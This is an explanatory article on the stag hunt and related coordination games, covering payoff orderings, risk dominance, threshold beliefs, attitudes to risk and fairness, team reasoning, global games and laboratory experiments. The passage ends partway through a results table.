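# Stag hunt and assurance games: how attitudes to risk and trust in others affect coordination on the best outcome

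## The stag hunt and how it differs from the snowdrift game

The stag hunt is a game in which two players choose at the same time between a joint project (hunting a stag) and a safe job that either could do alone (hunting a hare). If both choose the joint project, both get the best result. A player who chooses it alone gets the worst, and the safe job always gives a result in between. Neither player can gain by letting down a partner who cooperates, so players who care only about their own payoff would choose the safe job only if they doubted that their partner would cooperate.

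Economists use the game as a small model of larger situations. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) mentions bank runs, currency attacks and technologies that need a minimum number of users. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) adds the choice between consuming what one produces and taking it to a market, which is only worthwhile if other traders come too. In all of these situations, people can miss an outcome they all prefer, even if no one is greedy or foolish. Whether they miss it might depend on the payoffs, their attitudes to risk, what they expect of each other, or lasting differences between kinds of people. Distinguishing between these explanations requires calculations based on the game's payoffs.

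### From Rousseau's hunters to a table of payoffs

The name goes back to the eighteenth century, when Rousseau, in *Discourse on Inequality, No 2*, imagined early humans hunting deer in a group. Each hunter saw that he had to keep to his post for the hunt to succeed, but if a hare came within reach he went after it, and cared very little if his companions lost their prey as a result. Rousseau's story is about shortsightedness, and he called these people "perfect strangers to foresight". In the modern game, even a hunter with excellent foresight may take the hare, because he isn't sure the other hunter will hold his post.

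In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) pointed out that Rousseau did not say how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, or whether two deer hunters might go after the hare together. Skyrms assumed that a lone hunter never gets a deer and that the chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else. He found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If both row, both get what they want most, but a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

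The economist Amartya Sen came to the problem by asking how much a society should save for the future. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, distinguished two situations. In the isolation paradox, each person does better by holding back whatever the others do, even though everyone would prefer that all contribute. In the assurance problem, each person does better by contributing if all the others contribute, and better by holding back if they don't. The stag hunt is also called the "assurance game". Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that all the players would like to be sure the others will cooperate, because cooperating is then their own best choice. Solving the isolation paradox requires changing people's incentives, for example with a tax or a penalty, whereas people in an assurance problem only need confidence that the others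 will contribute.

Hunting stag counts as cooperating and hunting hare as defecting. Each player earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T.

| One player's payoff | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | R | S |
| Hunt hare | T | P |

The game is a stag hunt if R > T ≥ P > S. The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward (R), temptation (T), punishment (P) and sucker (S). These names fit the stag hunt a little awkwardly, because the "temptation" payoff is smaller than the reward.

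Authors differ on the exact ordering, mostly on where T belongs. Skyrms began with T = P, so that a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, and then also allowed T to be slightly larger because a lone hare hunter has no competition. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, require T to be strictly larger than P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry allows T and P in either order, as long as both lie between R and S. P would exceed T if two people caught hares more easily than one, but the entry matches its two hare-hunting stories to the opposite orderings, which looks like a mistake. Dal Bó and colleagues require only that T be less than R, while Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, give the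 case R > P > S > T a separate name, "coordination-II". Every version has R > T, P > S and R > P, and nearly everything that follows depends only on those three inequalities.

A player's best reply is the action that gives the highest payoff against a given choice by the partner. The best reply to a partner who hunts stag is to hunt stag, since R > T, and the best reply to a partner who hunts hare is to hunt hare, since P > S. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player could gain by switching alone. The stag hunt therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

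The stag hunt also has a third equilibrium, called the mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. A player is willing to randomize only if stag and hare have the same average payoff, which happens only when the partner hunts stag with one particular probability. If both players use exactly that probability, neither can do better by changing. This equilibrium is unstable. If either player becomes slightly more likely to hunt stag, the other's best reply is always to hunt stag, and if either becomes slightly less likely to, the other's best reply is always to hunt hare. The mixed equilibrium is more useful as a boundary between the all-stag and all-hare equilibria than as a prediction of what people will do.

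All of this assumes that the players choose without seeing each other's choice. If one hunter moved first in plain view, the difficulty would mostly disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that the second hunter will copy whatever the first one does, and the first hunter, able to work that out, goes for the stag. The ordinary game is hard because of strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what another person will choose rather than about dice or the weather.

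### Four games on one grid

The stag hunt and its three close relatives are easiest to compare by fixing two payoffs, R = 10 and P = 5, and varying the other two, T from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues used this grid of payoffs in an experiment in Barcelona, in which the same people played many games.

The game at each point on the grid depends on whether a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates (T above 10) and whether a player gains by cooperating with a partner who defects (S above 5).

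| | T below 10 | T above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **S above 5** | Harmony game: cooperate whatever the partner does | Snowdrift game: do the opposite of the partner |
| **S below 5** | Stag hunt: do the same as the partner | Prisoner's dilemma: defect whatever the partner does |

In the harmony game and the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about points doesn't need to consider what the partner will do. In a harmony game with T = 8 and S = 7, cooperating earns 10 instead of 8 against a cooperator and 7 instead of 5 against a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 12 and S = 2, defecting earns 12 instead of 10 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore get 5 each in this prisoner's dilemma, when they could have had 10.

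The prisoner's dilemma is far more famous than the stag hunt, and some theorists think it gets too much attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports an objection from critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so a "problem of cooperation" with that structure has no solution for rational players. Cooperation in a stag hunt is difficult but possible, which is closer to cooperation in ordinary life.

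Skyrms also showed that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. He took a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 and supposed that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Players choose between two plans for the whole sequence: always defect, or "Trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. The game lasts two and a half rounds on average, so two Trigger players, earning 3 points a round, expect 7.5 each. Someone who always defects against a Trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. The Trigger player in that pairing expects 4, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. The four totals, 7.5, 7, 5 and 4, are in the order of a stag hunt. The prospect of further rounds removes the temptation to defect against a Trigger player, but each player is unsure which plan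 the other has adopted.

The snowdrift game sits diagonally opposite the stag hunt on the grid, and its incentives are roughly opposite too. In the story on EvoLudo, an online tutorial about such games, a snowdrift blocks two drivers' way home, and each can shovel or stay in the car. A driver does best to stay in the car if the other shovels, but to shovel if the other won't, because shovelling alone is still better than spending the night on the road. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P.

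Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner’s Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, derive that order from a benefit b and a cost c. Each driver gains b from getting home, and c is the labour of clearing the road, which the two split if both dig. That makes R = b − c/2, T = b, S = b − c and P = 0. As long as b is larger than c, a driver who shovels alone does better than one who stays stranded. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove, and others call it chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards danger and the one who swerves loses face.

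Players in the stag hunt want to match each other's choice, while players in the snowdrift game want to differ. The pure-strategy equilibria of the snowdrift game are therefore the outcomes in which one driver digs and the other sits in the car. Two stag hunters agree on which equilibrium is better, so each only needs to believe that the other will hunt stag too. The two drivers disagree because each would rather be the one in the warm car, and the payoffs give no basis for choosing who should dig.

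### How sure of the partner a player has to be

Two equilibria don't give a single prediction, so game theorists have looked for principles for choosing between them. Two of these principles come from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibria do. In a stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is always the one in which both players hunt stag, because R > P. Economists also call it the efficient equilibrium.

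Their other principle, risk dominance, concerns how much doubt about the partner's choice an equilibrium can withstand. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either one. Hare then averages (T + P)/2 and stag averages (R + S)/2, so hare is risk dominant whenever T + P > R + S. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority where the two principles conflict, though according to van Damme and Carlsson they knew the justification was questionable. Saying that rational players will pick stag because it is better for the pair comes close to assuming that two people can reason as one, when each has to choose alone.

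Equal odds are only one possible belief, and there is no need to stop there. Let p be the probability, in a player's own estimation, that the partner will hunt stag. The player's average payoff from each action is:

- stag: pR + (1 − p)S
- hare: pT + (1 − p)P

Stag is at least as good when the upper line is no smaller than the lower one. Collecting terms gives p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). On the left is what hunting stag gains if the partner shows up, weighted by the chance of that, and on the right is what it loses if the partner doesn't. Solving for p gives the threshold belief, the lowest probability of a stag-hunting partner at which stag is worth choosing:

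p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

The mixed equilibrium is the case in which both players hunt stag with probability exactly p*.

Researchers often use 1 − p* instead of p*. This is the basin of attraction of stag, the highest probability of a hare-hunting partner at which stag is still the best reply. Dal Bó and colleagues treat it as a measure of how robust the efficient equilibrium is to strategic uncertainty, since a larger basin means that stag remains the best reply under greater doubt about the partner. Stag is risk dominant if its basin is larger than one half, which is equivalent to the equal-odds test.

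In one stag hunt from the grid, R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 2. Compared with hunting hare, hunting stag earns a player 3 points less if the partner hunts hare (2 instead of 5) and 2 points more if the partner hunts stag (10 instead of 8). The threshold is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6, so a player should hunt stag only if the partner is at least 60% likely to do so. Stag's basin of attraction is therefore 0.4, and hare is risk dominant.

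In the other game, T = 6 and S = 4. A player who is let down now loses only 1 point, and a successful hunt gains 4. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, the basin of stag grows to 0.8, and stag is risk dominant. The payoffs in the two equilibria are still 10 each and 5 each. The games differ only in the payoffs when players fail to match, and this difference lowers the level of trust a rational player needs from 60% to 20%.

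(These two games also show why the mixed equilibrium makes a poor forecast. In it, players hunt stag 60% of the time in the game where stag is riskier and 20% of the time in the game where it is safer, which is the reverse of what one would expect from people.)

Sixteen games with whole-number payoffs lie strictly inside the stag hunt's corner of the grid, with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. Hare is risk dominant in six of them, stag is risk dominant in six, and the other four are exact ties. Skyrms's version of the hunt, which is not on the grid, pays 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and nothing for a failed hunt, so its threshold is 0.75. Other games off the grid have much more extreme thresholds. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether the reader would accept a bet that wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both players would be better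 off if both accepted, but the threshold is 0.9, and van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk it over. Dal Bó and colleagues compare two games that differ only in S. Changing S from −1 to −100 raises the threshold from one third to about 0.98.

Coordination gets harder with more players if the hunt needs all of them. Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand never could. With Skyrms's payoffs, a hunter who needs nine others must be at least 75% sure that all nine will come to justify hunting stag. If the others decide independently, each must be about 97% likely to come. For a meadow that needs a thousand people, the figure is above 99.9%.

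The formula assumes that a player values a gamble at its average number of points. Dal Bó and colleagues note that the basin of stag is smaller for people who dislike risk. Two people facing the same payoffs can therefore have different thresholds, even if they hold the same beliefs about what the other player will do.

The same comparison of averages gives the opposite result in the snowdrift game. Keep R = 10 and P = 5, and set T = 12 and S = 7. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 7 + 3p on average and defecting earns 5 + 7p. Cooperating is better only if p is below 0.5, so confidence in the partner is now a reason to defect. Cooperating is also now the less risky action, since it earns 7 or 10 while defecting earns 5 or 12. In the stag hunt with T = 8 and S = 2, cooperating was the riskier action, earning 2 or 10 while hunting hare earned 5 or 8.

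The same belief about other people can therefore lead someone to cooperate in one game but not in the other. A player who wants as many points as possible and thinks that partners cooperate 70% of the time will hunt stag in that stag hunt but stay in the car in this snowdrift game. If the player thinks the figure is 40%, they will hunt hare but get out and shovel.

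## What theory says about cautious, hopeful, envious and trusting players

In the stag hunt with R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 2, a player who cares only about their average number of points should cooperate if the partner is more than 60% likely to. Other players may dislike gambling, focus on the best or worst possible outcome, or care how their score compares with their partner's. These attitudes change what each outcome is worth to a player, and therefore how confident the player must be in the partner before cooperating. In the snowdrift game, where T = 12 and S = 7 instead, a player who cares only about points should cooperate if the partner is less than 50% likely to.

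### Caution and hope

Economists describe a dislike of risk with a utility function, which converts points into how much a player values them. A risk-averse player values each extra point less than the one before. For example, a player whose utility is the square root of their points values an even chance of 2 or 10 points, which averages 6, only as much as about 5.2 points for certain. This certain amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent.

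For a player with square-root utility, the loss from hunting stag alone is √5 − √2, or about 0.82, and the gain from a successful hunt is √10 − √8, or about 0.33. This player hunts stag only if they think the probability that the partner will do so is above 0.82/(0.82 + 0.33), or about 0.71. If they put it at 65%, they go after the hare, while a player who maximizes expected points would hunt stag.

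In the snowdrift game, cooperating is worthwhile as long as p, the probability that the partner cooperates, is below (S − P)/((S − P) + (T − R)). A cautious player, who values payoffs by their square roots, has a cut-off of about 0.58 instead of 0.5. If the partner is 55% likely to shovel, the cautious driver therefore shovels, while a driver who maximises expected points stays in the car. Caution thus encourages cooperation in the snowdrift game, although it discourages it in the stag hunt.

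This reversal holds for any stag hunt with T ≥ P and any snowdrift game. In both games, a player's payoffs are lower when the partner defects (here 2 or 5 in the stag hunt, 5 or 7 in the snowdrift game) than when the partner cooperates (8 or 10, and 10 or 12). Risk-averse players care more about an extra point when their payoff is low than when it is high, so they care more about choosing well against a defector. The better choice against a defector is to hunt hare in the stag hunt and to shovel in the snowdrift game. Risk-averse people therefore can't be called cooperative or uncooperative without knowing which game they are playing.

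Some players might ignore probabilities. A pessimist who follows the maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case. This is hare, which never earns less than 5, while stag can earn as little as 2. An optimist who follows the maximax rule picks the action with the highest possible payoff. This is stag, which can earn 10, while hare earns at most 8. In the snowdrift game, the pessimist is the one who cooperates, because shovelling earns at least 7 and staying in the car can earn as little as 5. The optimist stays in the car because that can earn 12, while shovelling earns at most 10.

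Most people are presumably less extreme. They may have an estimate of what their partner will do but not much confidence in it. Economists call uncertainty about the odds "ambiguity", and *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006) examines how it affects play when people can respond to it with hope as well as fear. As a simple illustration, suppose a player's best estimate is that the partner is 70% likely to cooperate, but the player gives that estimate only half the weight. A pessimist gives the other half to the partner defecting, so acts as if the chance of cooperation were 35% and hunts hare. An optimist gives it to the partner cooperating, so acts as if the chance were 85% and hunts stag. Someone who saw only the players' choices could not tell this optimist from a player who really believes the chance is 85%.

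### Players who compare scores

Envy needs a different calculation, because an envious player cares about the partner's points as well as their own. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a simple formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a game for two, it is

utility = own points − α × (points behind) − β × (points ahead)

where α measures how much a player dislikes being behind and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α.

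A lone stag hunter in the example gets 2 while the partner gets 8. If α is 0.5 and β is zero, being 6 points behind lowers the value of the failed hunt from 2 to −1, and the threshold rises to 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. If the player dislikes being ahead just as much, so that β is also 0.5, catching a hare while the partner waits for the stag is worth only 5. The threshold then falls to about 0.55, slightly below that of a player who cares only about points. Disliking being behind therefore discourages stag hunting, but a general dislike of inequality need not.

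Some people enjoy being ahead, which corresponds to a negative β. If a player values each point of lead at more than 1/3 of a point, the 6-point lead adds more than 2 to the 8 points from hunting hare against a stag hunter. Hare is then better whatever the partner does, and for this player the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but leave them out of the model, because they have almost no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the experiments it was built to explain. In a stag hunt, however, if more than 40% of possible partners are like this and nobody can tell who they are, the chance of meeting a stag hunter is below 60%, and players who care only about their own points will hunt hare as well.

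Envy discourages cooperation in the snowdrift game too. A driver who shovels alone gets 7 while the other gets 12. With α at 0.5, the 5-point gap reduces the value of shovelling alone to 4.5, which is less than the 5 from staying stranded, so the envious driver never shovels.

The opposite of envy is concern for the partner. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, give the partner's payoff a weight of δ and the player's own payoff a weight of 1 − δ. They show that a player whose δ is above (P − S)/(T − S), which is one half in this stag hunt, will cooperate even when certain that the partner will defect. A smaller δ still lowers the threshold for cooperating, to 0.3 when δ = 0.25.

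| Player | Stag hunt: hunts stag if p is | Snowdrift: shovels if p is |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only points | at least 0.60 | at most 0.50 |
| Dislikes risk (square-root utility) | at least 0.71 | at most 0.58 |
| Likes risk (utility is points squared) | at least 0.37 | at most 0.35 |
| Looks at the worst case | never | always |
| Looks at the best case | always | never |
| Loses 0.5 per point behind | at least 0.75 | never |
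| Gains 0.5 per point ahead | never | at most 0.31 |
| Gives the partner's points a quarter of the weight | at least 0.30 | at most 0.81 |

Caution discourages cooperation in the stag hunt but encourages it in the snowdrift game. In both games, envy discourages cooperation and concern for the partner encourages it. A cautious player and an envious one may therefore both hunt hare, but the cautious player is likely to be the more cooperative of the two in the snowdrift game.

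### Three meanings of trust

People often say that a stag hunt is about trust. Trust here can mean a high estimate of the chance that the partner will cooperate, which is p in the formula. It can also mean a willingness to let one's own result depend on the partner's choice, which is reflected in the threshold, or goodwill towards the partner.

Trust in the partner does not by itself determine whether a player hunts stag. Suppose two players both think the partner is 65% likely to hunt stag, but they make different choices because only one of them dislikes risk. A third player thinks the chance is only 40% but hunts stag anyway, because this player gives the partner's points a quarter of the weight of their own. Someone who always cooperates may therefore look trusting while having no confidence that others will cooperate.

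In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tried to separate people's beliefs about other players from their attitudes to risk. They asked the same people for the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of a lottery with known odds, and instead of a place in a coordination game. The lottery choices showed how much each person disliked risk, so the researchers could use the game choices to infer what that person believed about the other players. The method assumes that people feel the same about risk from a die and risk from another person. Someone who would accept a 65% chance of winning on a die, but not the same chance when it depends on a stranger, would appear more pessimistic about strangers than they are.

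In *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2019) found in an experiment with 436 people that a preference for efficiency was the main motive for cooperating in a one-shot stag hunt. A wish to do the right thing mattered less, although earlier work had found it to be the main motive in the prisoner's dilemma. If efficiency means a large total payoff, caring about it amounts to giving both players' points equal weight. In the example, the total is 20 if both hunt stag and 10 otherwise, so someone who cares only about the total loses nothing by hunting stag.

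### How doubt feeds on itself

Suppose Ann and Ben both care only about their own points, and each would hunt stag if at least 60% sure that the other would too. If Ann thinks there is a 45% chance that Ben's confidence in her is below 60%, she can't be more than 55% sure that he will hunt stag, so she hunts hare. Her first-order belief, about what Ben will do, follows from her second-order belief, about what Ben expects her to do. Ben may in fact have been confident in her, in which case he hunts stag alone and catches nothing.

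The theory of global games shows how far such doubts can spread. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) assumes that players see the payoffs with a small error. In the stag hunt version, a shared stag is worth 10, a failed stag hunt is worth nothing, and a hare is worth an unknown amount x whatever the partner does. Before looking around, the hunters consider every value of x equally likely over a range that extends below 0 and above 10. Each then estimates x with an independent error.

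1. A hunter whose estimate is above 10 hunts hare, because even a successful stag hunt would be worth less.
2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 10 thinks it equally likely that the partner's estimate is higher or lower. There is at least a 50% chance that the partner hunts hare, so stag is worth at most 5 on average. Hare is clearly better, and it is still better for a hunter whose estimate is slightly below 10.
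3. Everyone can work this out, so the boundary above which hunters are sure to choose hare moves down. A hunter exactly at the new boundary again has at most a 50% chance of a stag-hunting partner, and again does better with hare.
4. The boundary keeps moving until it reaches 5, where hare is no longer worth more than an even chance of a shared stag.
5. The same reasoning works from the other end. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 always hunts stag, someone just above 0 can count on at least an even chance of company, and this boundary rises to 5.

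The only plan that survives is to hunt stag if the estimate is below 5 and hare if it is above 5. In each case, the plan picks the risk-dominant action.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through the same logic for two investors whose errors follow a bell curve. Applied to the hunters, with a standard deviation of 1 point, their formula lowers the upper boundary from 10 to about 8.5 in the first round and then to 7.5, 6.9, 6.4 and 6.0. Smaller errors make the steps shorter but don't change where they end. Two hunters who both estimate a hare at about 7, with tiny errors, know that a shared stag would be better for both. They hunt hare anyway, because one may think that the other may think, and so on, that a hare is worth more than 10. They lack common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

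The theory predicts hare in the game with T = 8 and S = 2, because the threshold is above one half. It also implies that attitudes to risk matter when the threshold is close to one half. With T = 6 and S = 2, the threshold is 0.43 for players who care only about expected points and 0.54 for players with square-root utility, so the prediction changes from stag to hare if both players are known to be cautious.

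Morris and Shin argue that players needn't think through such a long chain, since they can reach the same choice by assuming that the partner is equally likely to take either action and choosing the better response. This shortcut seems to be good advice, though people don't necessarily follow it. Heinemann and colleagues calculated that, for most of the people in their experiment, following the global-games solution would have given higher expected utility than any other strategy the researchers considered.

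Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object to the short-cut's use of even odds as a general rule for rational players. If the reasoning were valid, the partner would use it too, and a player could then predict the partner's choice with certainty. The criticism is fair, but it does not undermine the full argument, in which only a hunter exactly at the boundary thinks the odds are even, and a hunter far above it is almost certain that the partner will hunt hare.

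More seriously, the result depends on where the uncertainty comes from, as van Damme and Carlsson showed with a counterexample of their own. Suppose that staying out of the hunt is normally worth 7, but each hunter independently has a 5% chance of finding a hare worth more than 10. A hunter who finds no such hare can expect 9.5 from hunting stag if the partner also hunts stag whenever no such hare appears. That is more than 7, so hunting stag remains an equilibrium, as does hunting hare. The chain of doubt never starts because one hunter's luck carries no information about the other's. Van Damme and Carlsson argue that the right kind of uncertainty to assume depends on the situation.

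Public information can also undo the result. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list the criticism that market prices, which everyone can see, may coordinate players and bring back several equilibria. They also acknowledge the complaint that the precision of "noisy signals" is hard to argue about without knowing what these signals are in real life.

Van Damme and Carlsson's method and Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance agree for two hunters but differ for three who must all cooperate. The three should give up the stag once a hare is worth more than 3.3 under the first method, or 3.8 under the second. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that small errors still leave a single outcome when there are more players or more actions, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors.

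### Asking what "we" should do

Two rational hunters could both prefer the stag, know this about each other, and still have no sufficient reason to hunt it, which many people find absurd. Gold and Colman recount that Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, but that Harsanyi later abandoned this rule, persuaded by an argument from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In a stag hunt with T above P, a player wants the partner to hunt stag whatever the player intends to do. Even someone planning to hunt hare would gain from promising to hunt stag, so the promise is no evidence of what they will do. If an explicit agreement gives no assurance, it is hard to see why the attractiveness of the outcome alone would.

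In theories of team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what my partner will probably do?". A team reasoner looks for the pair of actions with the best result for the two players together and, if there is exactly one such pair, does their own part in it. In any stag hunt, both players should therefore hunt stag, and they will do so if it is common knowledge that both reason this way.

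Concern for the partner is a different thing. Gold and Colman illustrate this with the Hi-Lo game, in which two players choose high or low and get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Both players always earn the same, so caring about the partner doesn't change the payoffs, and high is still the best choice only if the partner also chooses high. Yet almost everyone chooses high in experiments. Gold and Colman add that concern for the partner can at best turn a stag hunt into a Hi-Lo game, which still has two equilibria. That seems too strong, because in the game with T = 8 and S = 2, a player who cares more about the partner's points than their own hunts stag whatever the partner does. In Aumann's version (R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0), however, the player would have to give the partner's points more than seven eighths of the weight, which is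 a lot to expect of anyone. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* calls the idea that changed payoffs cannot credibly reproduce team reasoning the "incompatibility claim", and asks whether a single model could cover both.

The main practical objection to team reasoning is that the partner may not be doing it. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) compares two answers. One is Michael Bacharach's theory, in which each player thinks in terms of "we" with some probability ω, and a team reasoner does what is best for the pair on average, given that probability. Suppose that the pair's payoff is the sum of both players' points and that anyone who isn't a team reasoner hunts hare. In Aumann's game, hunting stag is then best for the pair if ω is at least 0.75. With T = 8 and S = 2, any ω above zero is enough, because a failed hunt gives the pair 10 points in total, the same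 as two hares. But if only one partner in ten thinks as "we", a team reasoner averages 2.8 points, compared with 5.3 from hunting hare.

Robert Sugden finds this unacceptable, because he sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage. In his theory, people reason as a team only if they have grounds to believe that the others will too, perhaps because of a public commitment or long experience. This condition protects them from being let down, but it also brings back the original problem, that players need assurance about each other. Bacharach avoids that problem by suggesting that a game with one clearly best outcome tends to make people think as a group, which is a psychological claim that could turn out to be false. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that rationality requires a person to identify with a group, and think morality is a more promising basis for saying that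 people should.

Team reasoning and global games predict different responses to a change in payoffs. Moving from T = 8 and S = 2 to T = 6 and S = 4 switches the global-games prediction from hare to stag. A team reasoner who adds up the pair's points has no more reason to hunt stag in the second game than in the first, because the total when the players choose differently is 10 in both.

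## Experiments that vary the payoffs

Researchers can raise or lower the threshold belief by changing the payoffs, and then count how many people hunt stag. The subjects, mostly students, play for real money and see neutral labels such as "1" and "2" instead of "stag" and "hare". In most of these experiments, they play many rounds and change partners between rounds, so they learn how people in general behave without getting to know anyone in particular.

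### Early experiments in which hare won

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) mainly examines whether messages help people coordinate. Its sessions without messages became the standard example of coordination failure, in which players miss the equilibrium that is better for all of them. According to *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey of such experiments, players earned 1,000 points each if both hunted stag, nothing if they hunted stag alone, and 800 if they hunted hare, whatever their partner did. To do at least as well on average by hunting stag, a player therefore needed to be at least 80% sure that the partner would hunt stag too.

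*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) reanalysed data from this and nine other experiments and found that about 57% of the players hunted stag in the first round. The share was 27% a quarter of the way through the 22 rounds and 3% in the last round. This isn't surprising, because when 57% of partners hunt stag, hunting stag earns 570 points on average and hunting hare earns 800. Every player who notices this and switches to hare makes stag an even worse choice for the rest.

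Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, repeated the game at the University of Manchester with subjects who met a new partner in each of ten rounds. Without messages, both partners hunted stag in only 2% of the pairings, and one hunted stag alone in another 30%. Changing the payoffs to raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.875 made no significant difference, but there was so little stag hunting to begin with that it could hardly fall.

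Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) kept the threshold at 0.8 and varied how much players lost by choosing wrongly. In all three games, hunting stag paid 45 points if the other player also hunted stag and nothing otherwise, but the payoffs for hare differed.

| Payoffs for hare | Gain from joining a stag hunter (R − T) | Loss from hunting stag alone (P − S) | Sum of the two | Advantage of two stags over two hares (R − P) |
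|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 35, P = 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| T = 40, P = 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| T = 42, P = 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 33 |

The sum in the fourth column is the "optimization premium". Multiplying it by p − p*, the gap between a player's belief and the threshold, gives how many more points stag earns than hare on average. A player who thinks the partner is 60% likely to hunt stag should choose hare in all three games, but choosing stag instead earns an average of 10 fewer points when the premium is 50 and only 3 fewer when it is 15.

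Each game had eight sessions of eight people, who played for 75 rounds. Devetag and Ortmann report that play settled down faster when the premium was larger, and they count the experiment as evidence that people hunt more stag when mistakes lose them fewer points. Even so, by Silva's figures, stag hunting across the three games fell from 63% in the first round to 24% in the last. The design also has a weakness. In the game where mistakes lost the most points, two stag hunters earned only 5 points more than two hare hunters (last column), so people may have hunted hare there because they had so little to gain from hunting stag.

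### Pooling eight experiments

Other researchers found that subjects chose stag much more often. Schmidt, Shupp, Walker and Ostrom (2003) used games with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, and their subjects chose stag more often than not. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore collected the original data from eight experiments, with 970 subjects, 90 sessions and 18 combinations of payoffs. None of the sessions allowed messages or kept the same pairs together throughout. Dal Bó and colleagues compared the first round with the eighth, the last round that all the experiments reached.

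Payoff dominance did not predict what people did, since nobody hunted stag by round 8 in two of the payoff combinations. Risk dominance did somewhat better. Most people hunted stag by round 8 in both combinations where stag was risk dominant. But where hare was risk dominant, the rate of stag hunting in individual sessions ranged from 0% to 100%. People can evidently coordinate on stag even when a 50% chance that their partner will hunt stag would not justify hunting it.

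The basin of attraction of stag, which is one minus the threshold, explained part of the remaining variation. In round 1, its effect was too small to distinguish from zero once Dal Bó and colleagues controlled for risk dominance. By round 8, a basin larger by 0.1 went with a stag rate about 18 percentage points higher. Experience seems to have made people more sensitive to the payoffs, perhaps because players have to choose stag a few times when their partner doesn't before they learn how much they lose.

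Games with the same basin still gave quite different results, especially at 0.2. Some of this variation probably came from how experimenters paired players, because stag was more common where the same two players could expect to meet more often. The pooled data also covered a narrow range. Almost three quarters of the 18 payoff combinations had a basin between 0.2 and 0.33, and stag was risk dominant in only two.

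### Sixteen games at once

Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment at Brown University to fill in the missing range. In the main version, 70 undergraduates played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds. Players always earned 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare, while T and S varied. Each player had the same partner for all 16 games in a round, and no pair met in more than one round. At the end, the computer picked one game from one round at random, and players received 35 cents for each point they had earned in it.

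Each cell in the table below gives the percentages of people who hunted stag in the first and last rounds, followed by the basin of stag in brackets.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 60 → 50 (0.20) | 51 → 21 (0.14) | 39 → 11 (0.11) | 40 → 9 (0.09) |
| **T = 65** | 73 → 84 (0.56) | 56 → 36 (0.45) | 47 → 20 (0.38) | 44 → 10 (0.33) |
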